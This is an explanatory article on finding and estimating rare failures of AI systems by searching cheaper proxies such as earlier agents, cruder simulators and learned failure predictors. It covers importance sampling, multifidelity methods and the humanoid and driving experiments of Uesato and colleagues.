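# Finding rare failures of AI systems by searching a cheaper proxy first

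## Why random testing misses rare failures, and what a proxy offers

Developers usually test an AI system by running it in situations like those it will meet in use and counting how often it fails. This works well for common faults but badly for one that occurs once in a hundred thousand runs. Such a rare fault still matters in a car, or in an assistant that answers billions of requests. One remedy is to start with a proxy that takes fewer resources to test, such as an earlier version of the system, a cruder simulator, a smaller model or a learned predictor. Testers search the proxy for conditions that cause failure, then try those conditions on the actual system.

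The *target system* is the full system whose failures matter and whose test runs take many resources. A *proxy* is anything that takes fewer resources to run, or fails more readily, that testers search in place of the target. A *triggering condition* is an input, starting state or scenario under which a system fails. *Random testing* means running the target on conditions drawn at random from the distribution expected in use. Researchers also call it naive or vanilla Monte Carlo.

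### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose the target fails with probability p on each random test. The first failure takes 1/p tests on average, but it can take much longer. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). That chance is still 37% after 1/p tests, 13.5% after 2/p, and 5% after 3/p.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, the bound is the rate p at which n tests in a row would have only a 5% chance of all passing, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. So n tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to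 drug-safety evidence, applies it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and warns that the drug may still cause them. If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 500.

Showing that a machine rarely fails can take a very large amount of testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million good miles. To be reasonably confident that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles, the company must drive them at least 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it must drive them 300 million miles without a crash.

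They also trained software agents to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, where an episode is one run from one starting pose. Training took roughly 275,000 episodes. If a tester ran even more than that, say 300,000 random episodes on the median agent, the chance of seeing no falls would still be (1 − 1/110,000)^300,000, or about 6.5%. With 10,000 episodes, it would be 91%.

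Language models raise the same problem at a larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe a modern form of random testing in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, let the unreleased model write the next reply, and have another model grade it. Their study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. One hypothesis they registered in advance was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a detectable rate of about 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes about 100,000 clean conversations. A behaviour just under the threshold could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025)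 that a model can look safe in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information at deployment scale.

### Finding one failure and measuring the risk

Testers may want to find at least one condition that triggers a failure (*failure search*) or to estimate how often the target fails over the whole distribution of use (*risk estimation*). Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call these falsification and failure probability estimation. In their notation, x is a sequence of disturbances in the environment, f(x) is what then happens, and ψ is the safety property. Falsification requires finding a single x for which f(x) violates ψ, while failure probability estimation requires estimating the total probability of all such x.

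Even under random testing, estimating the failure rate takes more runs than finding one failure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many runs it takes for a language model that fails once in 100,000 queries. If the true failure rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate after n runs is about √(p/n), so reducing that error to a tenth of p takes 10 million runs. That is a hundred times the 100,000 runs in which a tester would expect to see one failure.

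Testers who aim their runs at suspicious conditions can also underestimate the risk, because a risk estimate has to include every kind of failure and they may find only some. Suppose a robot falls from two quite different kinds of starting pose, and each kind causes one fall in 200,000 runs. A search for failures succeeds if it finds either kind. But a risk estimate that counts only one kind is one in 200,000, half the true rate. With twenty such kinds, it would be too low by a factor of twenty.

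Search methods do tend to narrow in this way. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes falsification methods as prone to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that elicit bad behaviour. They argue that it finds extreme failures but doesn't measure how probable they are. Importance sampling, which tests suspicious conditions more often than they occur and then weights the results to correct for this, can estimate those probabilities under conditions described in the next section.

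A method that estimates the failure probability well also finds individual failures, and *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for concentrating on estimation for this reason. Searching for failures does not in itself give an estimate of their probability. Even the 3/n bound does not apply when a search finds nothing, because its test conditions did not come from the distribution of use.

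### Why searching the target itself is often not enough

Targeted testing can be more efficient than random testing because failures cluster. Kim and colleagues took templates of school mathematics problems, varied the names and numbers in them, and recorded which problems three small language models got wrong. On one template, about 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, were on problems containing the fraction 2/7. Most random samples use other values, on which the model almost never errs. Kim and colleagues used the model's errors to learn where to sample, which cut the number of runs needed for an equally precise estimate by a factor of up to 156.

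Their method needs errors to learn from, however, and they left out model-template pairs that produced too few. This problem is severe for the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues estimate that it would take well over 300,000 episodes to learn when the final agent will fall using data from that agent alone.

Some tests can measure how close a system came to failing. A car that misses a pedestrian by half a metre has come closer to failing than one that misses by five, and Corso and colleagues list miss distance as a common guide for search. When each run only passes or fails, and almost every run passes, a search has nothing to guide it. A proxy that fails more often, or that testers can run far more often, gives testers failures to learn from.

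### Four kinds of proxy

Engineers in other fields have long combined fast, approximate models with slower, more accurate ones. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes the common principle as using the fast model for speed while continuing to return to the slower one for accuracy. Replacing the slower model entirely is faster still, but the accuracy of the result is then usually unknown. When testing AI systems, the fast model, or proxy, takes four main forms.

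**An earlier or weaker version of the agent.** Uesato and colleagues used records from the humanoid's training, since agents from earlier in training fall more often. Each run of such an agent takes as much compute as a run of the finished one, but failures appear in fewer runs. In this case, the data had already been collected during training.

One kind of proxy is a **lower-fidelity simulator**, which reproduces the system and its world less closely. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian on a crosswalk and made several versions of the scene that needed less computation. One version advanced in steps of 0.5 seconds instead of the detailed simulator's 0.1 seconds. Another rounded every quantity to one decimal place, and a third switched off the filter that smooths the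 car's noisy readings of the pedestrian's position.

A proxy can be a smaller model that was trained separately from the target. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested three assistants of different strength on questions about meeting transcripts, and checked whether the questions that one assistant failed also caused another to fail. The weakest assistant was GPT-4.1-mini and the strongest was GPT-5.2-chat. There is less reason to expect separately trained models to fail in the same places than to expect this of two stages of a single training run.

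A **learned failure predictor** estimates the probability of failure for a condition without running the target. Uesato and colleagues trained a small neural network on the falls of the earlier agents, so their method builds one kind of proxy from another. *Bayesian Safety Validation* instead fits its predictor to the behaviour of the system under test. Querying a predictor takes almost no time compared with a real run, but training it requires collecting failures first.

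### The common procedure

Whatever the proxy, the work follows much the same order.

1. *Search the proxy.* Testers run it on many conditions, or let an optimiser steer it towards failure, and keep the conditions that look dangerous.
2. *Rank the candidates.* For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues drew 10,000 starting poses at a time from the ordinary distribution and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall.
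3. *Run the target on the best.* Sometimes the condition needs adapting on the way. Koren and colleagues used each failure from the cheap simulator as a starting point for a further search in the detailed one, because a collision that narrowly fails to happen there may have a real collision close by.
4. *Confirm or reject.* If the target fails, the testers have what they wanted. If not, they go to the next candidate. Koren and colleagues set a limit in advance on how long to keep trying before they gave a candidate up.

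Peherstorfer and colleagues call the general pattern *filtering*: the expensive model runs only where a cheap one gives reason to.

When the target behaves randomly, one clean run is not enough to rule out a condition as a cause of failure. A condition that causes a fall 30% of the time will pass a single test 70% of the time. Confirmation is more solid, because a failure seen on the target is genuine however crude the proxy was. This limits the harm a poor proxy can do. It wastes target runs and overlooks failures, but it cannot add a false one to the confirmed list.

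### Counting what carries over

Four terms describe how well a proxy works. The *transfer rate* is the share of triggering conditions found in the proxy that also make the target fail. *Lift* is the transfer rate divided by the target's failure rate on conditions chosen without the proxy. A *spurious failure* is a proxy failure that the target does not share, and a *missed failure* is a target failure that the proxy gives no sign of.

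An invented example shows how these can differ. In a million conditions drawn from the distribution of use, the target fails on 100, a failure rate of one in 10,000. Two proxies are available, a fragile one that fails easily and a sturdy one that seldom fails.

| | Fragile proxy | Sturdy proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on which the proxy fails | 1,000 | 10 |
| Of these, conditions on which the target fails too | 50 | 9 |
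| Spurious failures | 950 | 1 |
| Missed failures (out of 100) | 50 | 91 |
| Transfer rate | 5% | 90% |
| Lift | 500 | 9,000 |

The fragile proxy has a low transfer rate, since 19 of every 20 candidates are spurious. But a tester who tries its candidates on the target needs only about 20 target runs to find each confirmed failure, while random testing needs 10,000. The lift is the ratio of these two numbers, which is 500.

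The target shares 90% of the sturdy proxy's failures, but the proxy misses 91 of the target's 100 failures. The transfer rate does not measure how many failures a proxy misses. A proxy that failed on 100 conditions, 90 of them shared with the target, would have the same transfer rate and miss only 10.

Lift counts only target runs, so a full comparison must also include the proxy runs. If the tester samples the fragile proxy blindly, each confirmed failure takes 20,000 proxy runs (a million divided by 50), and the method uses less compute than random testing only if a proxy run takes less than about half the compute of a target run. For the sturdy proxy, each confirmed failure takes about 111,000 proxy runs, and the break-even point falls to about 9% of the compute of a target run. The sturdy proxy can therefore need more total compute than the fragile one despite its far higher lift, unless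 a directed search finds its failures faster than blind sampling does.

Transfer rates from different studies also mean little without their baselines. In Khairy and colleagues' work on meeting assistants, the strongest model failed 17 to 20% of the questions that weaker models had failed, compared with 5.2% of the questions from a search aimed at it directly. This transfer rate is more than three times that of the fragile proxy, but it is less than four times its own baseline.

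It takes only one or a few runs of the target to show that a failure found in the proxy is spurious. Failures that the proxy missed are harder to find, because the procedure never runs the target on conditions that looked safe in the proxy. Finding them requires testing the target at random on those conditions, which with the fragile proxy takes about 20,000 runs per failure, twice as many as random testing needed at the start.

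## What the mathematics guarantees and what it assumes

A proxy can be good enough to find a failure and still make an estimate of the risk unreliable. We can see why by starting with a perfect failure predictor, working out the best way to use it, and then looking at what happens as its predictions get worse.

### Searching with a perfect predictor and with an imperfect one

Write f\*(x) for the true probability that the target fails when a run starts from condition x. If testers knew f\*, the best search would be to run the target repeatedly on x\*, the condition with the highest failure probability, until it failed. Uesato and colleagues state this result and leave the proof to the reader, but it is short. Every run fails with probability at most f\*(x\*), and a pass gives the testers no reason to switch conditions because they already know every probability. So any plan takes at least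 1/f\*(x\*) runs on average, and repeating x\* takes exactly that many. If the target fails 30% of the time on x\*, the search takes about 3.3 runs on average, however rare failures are overall.

In practice testers only have an approximation f. If they keep testing the condition where f is highest and the target never fails there, the search never ends. Finding the maximum of a neural network over all possible conditions can also be hard. Uesato and colleagues therefore draw n random conditions, run the target on the one where f is highest, and draw n new ones if the target passes.

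The choice of n determines how much the search relies on the predictor. With n = 1 it is random testing, and with a very large n it is close to repeating the top condition. Suppose the target fails only in a region that holds 1% of conditions, where it fails one time in 1,000. Random testing then needs 100,000 runs on average to find a failure. The predictor scores this region highly, but it scores a decoy region even higher. The decoy region holds 0.1% of conditions, and the target never fails there. With n = 100, most batches contain no decoy, and the search takes about 1,700 target runs. With n = 10,000, nearly every batch contains one, so the search almost always tests a decoy and takes about 22 million runs. Uesato and colleagues used n = 1,000 for a simulated car and 10,000 for the humanoid, and values ten times larger worked even better, which suggests that their predictors had no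 serious decoys.

### Estimating the failure rate

Let π(x) be the density of conditions in use. The failure rate is then

p = ∫ f\*(x) π(x) dx.

In importance sampling, testers draw n conditions from a different density q, chosen to favour suspicious ones. They run the target once on each and record c = 1 for a failure and c = 0 for a pass. Then they multiply each result by a weight, w(x) = π(x)/q(x), and take the average:

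p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xₜ) cₜ.

If q selects a condition ten times as often as it occurs in use, a failure there counts for a tenth. The expected value of each term is

∫ q(x) · [π(x)/q(x)] · f\*(x) dx = ∫ π(x) f\*(x) dx = p.

The sampling density cancels, so the estimate is right on average whichever q the testers choose. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased.

The cancellation only works where q(x) is greater than zero. If the target can fail on conditions that q never selects, the integral leaves out those failures, and the estimate is too low on average no matter how many runs are made. The *support condition* therefore requires q(x) to be positive wherever π(x)f\*(x) is positive. Testers do not know where f\* is zero, so it is safer to make q positive on every condition that can occur in use. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) adopt this stricter version in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis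 in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, and point out that, as long as it holds, errors in the proxy make the estimate less efficient but do not bias it.

### Why the best density uses a square root

Although every allowed q gives the right answer on average, some give much more variable answers than others. Since c is 0 or 1, c² = c, and the variance of the estimate is

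(1/n) [ ∫ π(x)² f\*(x)/q(x) dx − p² ].

Only the integral depends on q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit for it:

( ∫ π(x) √f\*(x) dx )² ≤ ∫ π(x)² f\*(x)/q(x) dx × ∫ q(x) dx.

The last integral equals 1 because q is a probability density. The left-hand side does not contain q, so it is a lower bound for every choice of q. The two sides are equal when q(x) is proportional to π(x)√f\*(x). The best plan therefore samples each condition in proportion to its frequency times the square root of its failure probability.

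If the condition fully determines the outcome, f\* is always 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, so the best density covers exactly the conditions that fail. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) proves that a single run from this density would give the exact failure rate, since every condition drawn from it fails and has weight p. Nobody can use this density directly, because calculating the weight requires knowing p, but it serves as a target for approximation.

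The square root matters in practice when chance also affects the outcome. Suppose two regions each hold 1% of conditions, with failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. The square-root rule samples the more dangerous region ten times as often as the other, although the target fails there a hundred times as often. Either sampling it a hundred times as often or dividing the runs equally would take about two-thirds more target runs for the same precision.

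To sample from this density, Uesato and colleagues draw a condition x from π and accept it with probability √f(x). They discard rejected draws without running the target, so each one takes only a query to the predictor. They also average √f over many draws from π to estimate the constant used in the weights.

Replacing the exponent ½ with an adjustable number α allows for an imperfect predictor. A larger α may work better if the predicted failure probability f is too high, and a smaller one if f is too low. Setting α to 0 gives random testing. Renganathan and Booth use α = 0.97 for systems without randomness, where the predicted probabilities express uncertainty about a fixed outcome. As that uncertainty disappears, the predictions approach 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so the choice of a positive α makes no difference in the long run.

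### Learning where the target fails from a weaker agent

All this assumes a predictor that is at least roughly right, and the target fails too rarely to train one. Uesato and colleagues use a simple model to explain why the failures of weaker agents might be enough. Suppose the failure probability is a product,

f\*(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where θ describes the agent, g(x) is how difficult the condition is, and h(θ) is how fragile the agent is. A weaker agent whose h is r times the target's fails r times as often on every condition. If learning g to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of failures, testers can learn it r times as fast from the weaker agent. For instance, collecting 500 failures takes about 50 million runs of a target that fails once in 100,000, but only 50,000 runs of an agent that fails once in 100.

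h is still hard to learn for the target because the target's failures are rare. In this model, however, errors in h do no harm. Multiplying every prediction by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, so a search runs the same conditions. In risk estimation, √h cancels because it appears in both the sampling density and its normalising constant. The predictions can therefore be far too high or too low overall, as long as the ratios between conditions are right.

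The product form is a strong assumption because it implies that every agent fails on the same conditions and in the same proportions. It also limits how much weaker the other agent can be. If the weaker agent fails r times as often as the target on every condition, the target cannot fail more than 1/r of the time on any condition, because no probability can exceed 1. On the humanoid, the poses that the predictor selected made the median agent fall about once in 33 runs, so if the product form held exactly, no earlier agent could have fallen more than about 33 times as often.

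Uesato and colleagues say that the strict form does not hold in practice. Their neural network takes both the condition and a description of the agent as input, so with enough data it can learn that some conditions become safe sooner than others. They also accept that the approach is insufficient if the target's failures look nothing like those of the weaker agents.

The methods can still work when the product is not exact. A search only needs some of the top-ranked conditions to be ones where the target fails. A risk estimate requires more, because the predictions must not be far too low anywhere the target fails. Suppose the weaker agent failed equally often in two regions, and further training removed the failures in one of them. Half the target runs would then go to the region without failures, and both tasks would take about twice as many runs as necessary. If further training instead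 created a failure in a region where the weaker agent was safe, the predictor would give that region a probability near zero. A search could still find failures elsewhere, but the risk estimate could be badly wrong.

### An estimate that is unbiased and nearly always wrong

Suppose regions A and B each hold 1% of conditions, and the target fails with probability 0.001 in each region and never fails elsewhere. Then p is 0.00002, or one in 50,000. The proxy predicts a failure probability of 0.25 in A and 0.000001 everywhere else, including B. The support condition holds because the prediction is never zero.

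The square roots of these predictions are 0.5 and 0.001. The normalising constant is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599. Of 10,000 target runs, about 8,347 (a share of 0.005/0.00599) go to A, and the remaining 1,653 go elsewhere.

| | Region A | Region B | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conditions | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Target's failure probability | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Proxy's prediction | 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
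| Target runs, of 10,000 | about 8,350 | 17 | about 1,640 |
| Weight of each run | 0.012 | 6 | 6 |
| Failures expected | 8.3 | 0.017 | 0 |

In about 98% of such evaluations, the tester finds no failure in B. The eight or so failures in A, with their small weights, add up to about 0.00001, half the true risk. In the remaining evaluations, a single failure in B adds 6/10,000 = 0.0006, which makes the estimate about 30 times the true risk. The estimator is unbiased because the low and high results average exactly 0.00002 over all evaluations, but a tester normally runs only one.

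The tester also couldn't detect this problem from the data in a typical evaluation. The standard error, calculated in the usual way from the failures in A, would be about 0.0000035. The tester would report a rate of 0.00001, and the true rate would be almost three standard errors away. Repeating the evaluation would usually give a similar result and make the tester more confident in it.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimates show good coverage of the possible failures, because badly undersampling one kind of failure would greatly increase the variance. They could check this against millions of random runs. But their main measure of success is whether an estimate falls within a factor of three of the true rate, so an estimate of half the true rate passes. They also tried stricter and looser factors.

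The same proxy works well for finding failures. If testers draw 1,000 conditions at a time and run the target on the one with the highest prediction, nearly every run goes to A. They find a failure after about 1,000 target runs, compared with 50,000 for random testing.

### Mixing in random tests

The simplest protection is to draw some of the conditions at random. If a share η of the target runs comes from π and the rest from q, the combined density is at least ηπ(x) everywhere, so the weights cannot exceed 1/η. If half the conditions are drawn at random, the weights never exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of random testing.

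In the two-region example, making half the runs random reduces the overestimates but does little to find region B. B receives 58 of 10,000 runs instead of 17, and 94% of evaluations still find no failure there. When a failure does occur there, the estimate is about nine times too high instead of 30. Lowering α to ¼ does slightly better here, with 82 runs in B, but testers could not know in advance that this was the right exponent.

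Renganathan and Booth's proxy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the target's output for each condition, along with a margin of uncertainty. After each batch of target runs, they refit the proxy and draw the next batch from a mixture of predicted failures and random conditions. The random share shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the total number of random tests grows without limit, so every region that can occur in use is eventually tested.

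On a mathematical test function with four failure regions, the first five runs found one region, and the method had found all four after 45 runs. But the function had only two inputs, and its output showed how close each run had come to failing. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that their method scales poorly to many inputs. Their guarantee is also about the long run, and in the two-region example even pure random testing takes 100,000 runs on average to produce one failure in B.

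### Running both estimators side by side

As a different safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing and importance sampling in parallel. If random testing finds several failures, testers use its estimate. Otherwise, they use the importance sampling estimate. In the worst case, this takes twice as many runs as random testing alone.

The safeguard limits waste when the budget is large, but testers with a small budget can still get the wrong estimate. With 10,000 random runs in the two-region example, they would expect only 0.2 failures, so they would almost always fall back on the importance-sampling estimate, which is usually half the true rate. With 250,000 random runs, they would expect five failures, about half of them in B, and the random estimate would correct the mistake. But by then they would have done the testing that the proxy was supposed to help them avoid.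 Uesato and colleagues reply that random testing on a practical budget often finds no failures, so any targeted method is a large improvement.

They also argue that two features of their predictors make underestimates less likely. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the target's probability of failure. The humanoid predictor compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones in its training data, and its prediction moves towards 50% if none is very similar, so more target runs go to unfamiliar conditions. This second feature doesn't help in a region where the weaker agents ran many times and passed, and only the target fails.

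### Correcting for the gap between proxy and target

Testers can also use the proxy to calculate part of the answer, then use target runs to correct it. Renganathan and Booth split the failure rate into two parts:

target's failure rate = proxy's failure rate + average of (target result − proxy result).

Testers can measure the proxy's failure rate very precisely with many proxy runs. They estimate the average difference between target and proxy outcomes, or *residual*, from fewer target runs. A spurious failure counts as −1 in this average and a missed failure as +1. If testers draw the target conditions from a density other than π, they give each difference the usual weight.

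The correction adds noise of its own, so it does not always help. Renganathan and Booth prove that it reduces the variance if there are more proxy runs than target runs and the proxy's result is not too negatively correlated with the residual. For rare failures, random target runs and a very large number of proxy runs, this condition means that the transfer rate must be above about 50%. The variance is then proportional to the number of target failures without the correction, and to the number of disagreements between proxy and target with it. The correction therefore removes the variance from shared failures but adds variance from spurious ones.

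In the earlier example of two proxies, the target fails on 100 of a million conditions. The fragile proxy differs from the target on 1,000 of the million conditions (950 spurious failures and 50 missed ones), so the correction makes the variance ten times as large. The sturdy proxy differs on 92, so the correction reduces the variance by 8%.

Engineers can avoid the increase by giving the proxy's results a smaller coefficient, a method called *control variates*. According to Chaudhuri and Willcox, if proxy runs required no compute, the best coefficient would multiply the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. They stress that this must be the correlation between pass-or-fail results, not just between raw outputs. For the fragile proxy ρ² is only 0.025, and for the sturdy one 0.08, so control variates can reduce the variance by at most about 8%, even though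 both proxies are excellent guides to where failures are. Chaudhuri and Willcox recommend control variates when the proxy is accurate across the whole range of inputs, and importance sampling when a small region of rare events dominates the result.

Renganathan and Booth's version has a further problem because it corrects the proxy using the same target runs that trained it. The Gaussian process in their equations has no noise term, so it passes exactly through its training data and the residual on those runs is zero. Only new runs can reveal a gap between the proxy and the target. Their claim that the corrected estimate is unbiased therefore holds only if the correction uses target runs that were not used to fit the proxy. Older two-stage methods keep separate runs for this purpose, which increases the number of runs they need. However testers choose the runs, the correction cannot account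 for region B until the target fails in a run there.

### Multifidelity importance sampling

The derivation of importance sampling holds for any proxy, not only a learned predictor. In *multifidelity importance sampling*, testers construct q using a model of the system that needs less computation. In the standard procedure, which Chaudhuri and Willcox describe, testers run this model on many conditions and keep those on which it fails. They fit q, a mixture of Gaussian densities, to these failures, then draw new conditions from q and run the target on them.

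Testers cannot simply sample from the conditions that the proxy fails. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, explain that q would then be zero on every missed failure, and the weights there would not exist. They use a softer density,

q(x) ∝ π(x) exp(−ℓ tanh h(x)),

where h(x) is the proxy's safety margin, negative when the proxy fails. The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1. As a result q is never zero, and it cannot favour one condition over another by more than a factor of e^(2ℓ). With ℓ = 2, for example, a condition on which the proxy clearly fails gets at most about 55 times the emphasis of a clearly safe one. Setting ℓ = 0 gives random testing. A larger ℓ concentrates the runs more, but it also increases the weights on failures the proxy missed, so Cheng and Doostan look for the value that minimises the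 variance.

The density of a mixture of Gaussians is also never exactly zero, but it can be extremely small far from the proxy's failures. A target failure there gets a huge weight, as in region B.

### When a better proxy stops being worth it

A more accurate proxy reduces the number of target runs but usually takes more computation itself. Alsup and Peherstorfer (2021), in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs*, study this trade-off. They write the total cost as

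mC + Mc,

where m is the number of target runs, C the cost of each one, M the number of proxy runs, and c the cost of each of those. They prove that, for a fixed error tolerance, the number of target runs needed is at most a constant multiplied by e^(Kδ), where δ is the proxy's error and K is another constant. As δ approaches zero this factor approaches 1, so the bound on target runs levels off while the cost of the proxy continues to rise.

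It levels off above the ideal because even a perfect proxy would not give a perfect sampling density. Alsup and Peherstorfer fit a single Gaussian to the proxy's highest peak, and the true density generally has a different shape.

To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose the target needs 1,000 × e^δ runs, the proxy needs 100,000, and making the proxy ten times more accurate means each of its runs takes ten times as much compute.

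| Proxy's error δ | Target runs | Cost of proxy runs, in target runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,718 | 10 | 2,728 |
| 0.1 | 1,105 | 100 | 1,205 |
| 0.01 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

The first improvement saves 1,613 target runs for the price of 90. The second saves 95 for the price of 900.

The best accuracy for the proxy also depends on how precise the final estimate has to be. Alsup and Peherstorfer analyse a case in which the proxy's error shrinks in proportion to a setting such as a simulation's step size, while the compute it needs grows in inverse proportion to that setting. If the tolerated mean squared error falls by a factor of 100, the best proxy becomes only ten times more accurate. The compute needed for target runs rises about a hundredfold, and the compute for proxy runs rises tenfold. Their theorem applies to smooth densities with thin tails, which arise when fitting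 physical models to measurements. Rare pass-or-fail results do not meet its assumptions, so in AI testing the theorem can guide the trade-off but does not give a formula for it.

### The break-even rule

Suppose random testing needs m₀ target runs to get the same result that takes m target runs with the proxy. Comparing the total costs, the proxy pays when

Mc < (m₀ − m)C.

The proxy runs must take less time in total than the target runs they save. The proxy's total includes any time spent building or training it. If the proxy is a set of records from earlier in training, the runs add no time because they have already been done. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments on the car and the humanoid, the time saved easily exceeded the time spent training a predictor.

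The fragile proxy's break-even point was about half the cost of a target run for failure search, but it is much lower for risk estimation. The proxy misses half the target's failures, which lie among the 999,000 conditions it passes. It doesn't distinguish between those conditions, so testers can only sample them at random. Even if measuring the failures it catches took no target runs, testers would still need about half as many target runs as random testing does.

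Random testing needs a million target runs to get a standard error of a tenth of the failure rate. If testers instead direct 1% of their target runs to conditions that the fragile proxy fails, they need about 550,000. The proxy fails only one condition in 1,000, so finding enough of them takes about 5.5 million proxy runs, and checking the randomly drawn conditions takes another half a million. Saving 450,000 target runs makes up for these proxy runs only if a proxy run uses less than about 7% of the resources of a target run. The sturdy proxy misses 91 of the 100 failures, so it could save at most about 9% of the target runs, despite its lift of 9,000.

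In the two-region example, square-root sampling has three times the variance of random testing, so it would need three times as many target runs to reach the same standard error. Using that proxy would therefore be less efficient than random testing even if running the proxy took no compute.

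## Experiments with earlier versions of the same agent

A predictor trained on earlier versions of an agent is useful only if the finished agent still fails in similar conditions. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested this on agents that learned by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning. Five agents drove a car, and five kept a humanoid body standing. The simulation also let the team run millions of random tests to measure how often each agent failed, and check the predictor against the results.

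### The driving and humanoid tasks

The driving agents controlled a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, with no other cars on the track. They earned more reward for moving faster along the track. Hitting a wall ended the episode and counted as a failure. The condition was the shape of the track, described by twelve numbers that gave the positions and curvatures of points along it. The team drew these points at random and rejected any track that crossed itself.

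The humanoid body ran in the MuJoCo physics simulator and had 21 degrees of freedom, or independent ways for its joints to move. The agents earned reward for keeping its head high, and an episode ended as a failure if the head dropped below 0.7 metres. The condition was the body's starting pose.

To collect starting poses, Uesato and colleagues recorded 100,000 runs of a separately trained agent. They discarded every run that ended in a fall and the first ten seconds of the others, which left about 60 million poses. The separately trained agent had stayed up after each of these poses, so an impossible starting pose could not explain a fall by the agent under test. With so many poses, the agent under test had probably never encountered the exact one it started from.

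The team took extra steps to make failures rare. They trained the driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which cut the failure rate about twentyfold. During testing, each driving agent always took its most probable action instead of choosing one at random according to its probabilities, which roughly halved the failure rate again. Demonstrations from the separately trained agent cut the humanoid's failure rate about fourfold.

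The driving agents crashed fairly often, between once in 200 and once in 2,700 episodes, while the humanoid agents fell between once in 60,000 and once in 180,000. Random testing can find the driving failures fairly easily, so the humanoid is the better test of a method for finding rare failures.

### Training the failure predictor

Reinforcement learning produces a record of failures as a by-product, because the agent fails many times while it learns. The team trained the predictor on the starting condition and outcome of each episode. They also gave it the agent's stage of training and the amount of random noise in its actions, each as a fraction of its maximum.

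The noise was meant to help the agents explore. Many copies of the humanoid agent ran in parallel during training, some with no noise in their actions and others with a lot. The noisy copies were weaker, so they added failures to the log even late in training.

The method uses these two inputs to relax the strict product rule of the previous section. To score poses for the agent under test, testers enter that agent's stage and noise level.

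The team left out the early part of the log, keeping the last 150,000 of about 270,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 of about 275,000 humanoid episodes. Early in training the agents failed very often, and an agent that falls from nearly every pose gives little information about which poses are hard. Discarding more of the log would bring the remaining versions closer to the finished agent but leave fewer failures to learn from.

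For driving, the predictor was an ordinary neural network with four layers of 32 units. The most reliable humanoid agents fell so seldom that the team chose a design that makes more use of each recorded fall. It converts a pose into 16 numbers, finds the 32 nearest examples in the log, and predicts a failure probability of

(b + total weight of the neighbours that failed) / (2b + total weight of all the neighbours).

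A neighbour at distance d has weight e^(−d²/2), so close neighbours count most, and b is a learned constant. Suppose b is 0.1, each of the 32 neighbours has a weight of 0.5, and three failed. The prediction is then (0.1 + 1.5)/(0.2 + 16), or about 10%. A single recorded fall raises the prediction for every pose near it, whereas an ordinary network may need many similar falls before its predictions change much.

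Uesato and colleagues tuned these designs on episodes held out from the training log. They did not tune on the results of the failure search, because testers of a real system would have no failures of the target to use.

### How many episodes the search took

The team searched in batches, as described earlier, with 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses in each. To measure the average length of a search, they ran 20,000 guided episodes and 5 million random ones per agent. For the median humanoid agent, these runs come to about 600 guided falls and 45 random ones, so both averages are fairly precise.

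| Episodes to find one failure | Lowest of five agents | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, random testing | 200 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Driving, with predictor | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Humanoid, random testing | 60,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Humanoid, with predictor | 19 | 33 | 56 |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 198 on driving and 3,100 on the humanoid. These are medians of the ratios for individual agents, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the medians in the table. The smallest reduction for any agent was 65-fold on driving and 2,100-fold on the humanoid.

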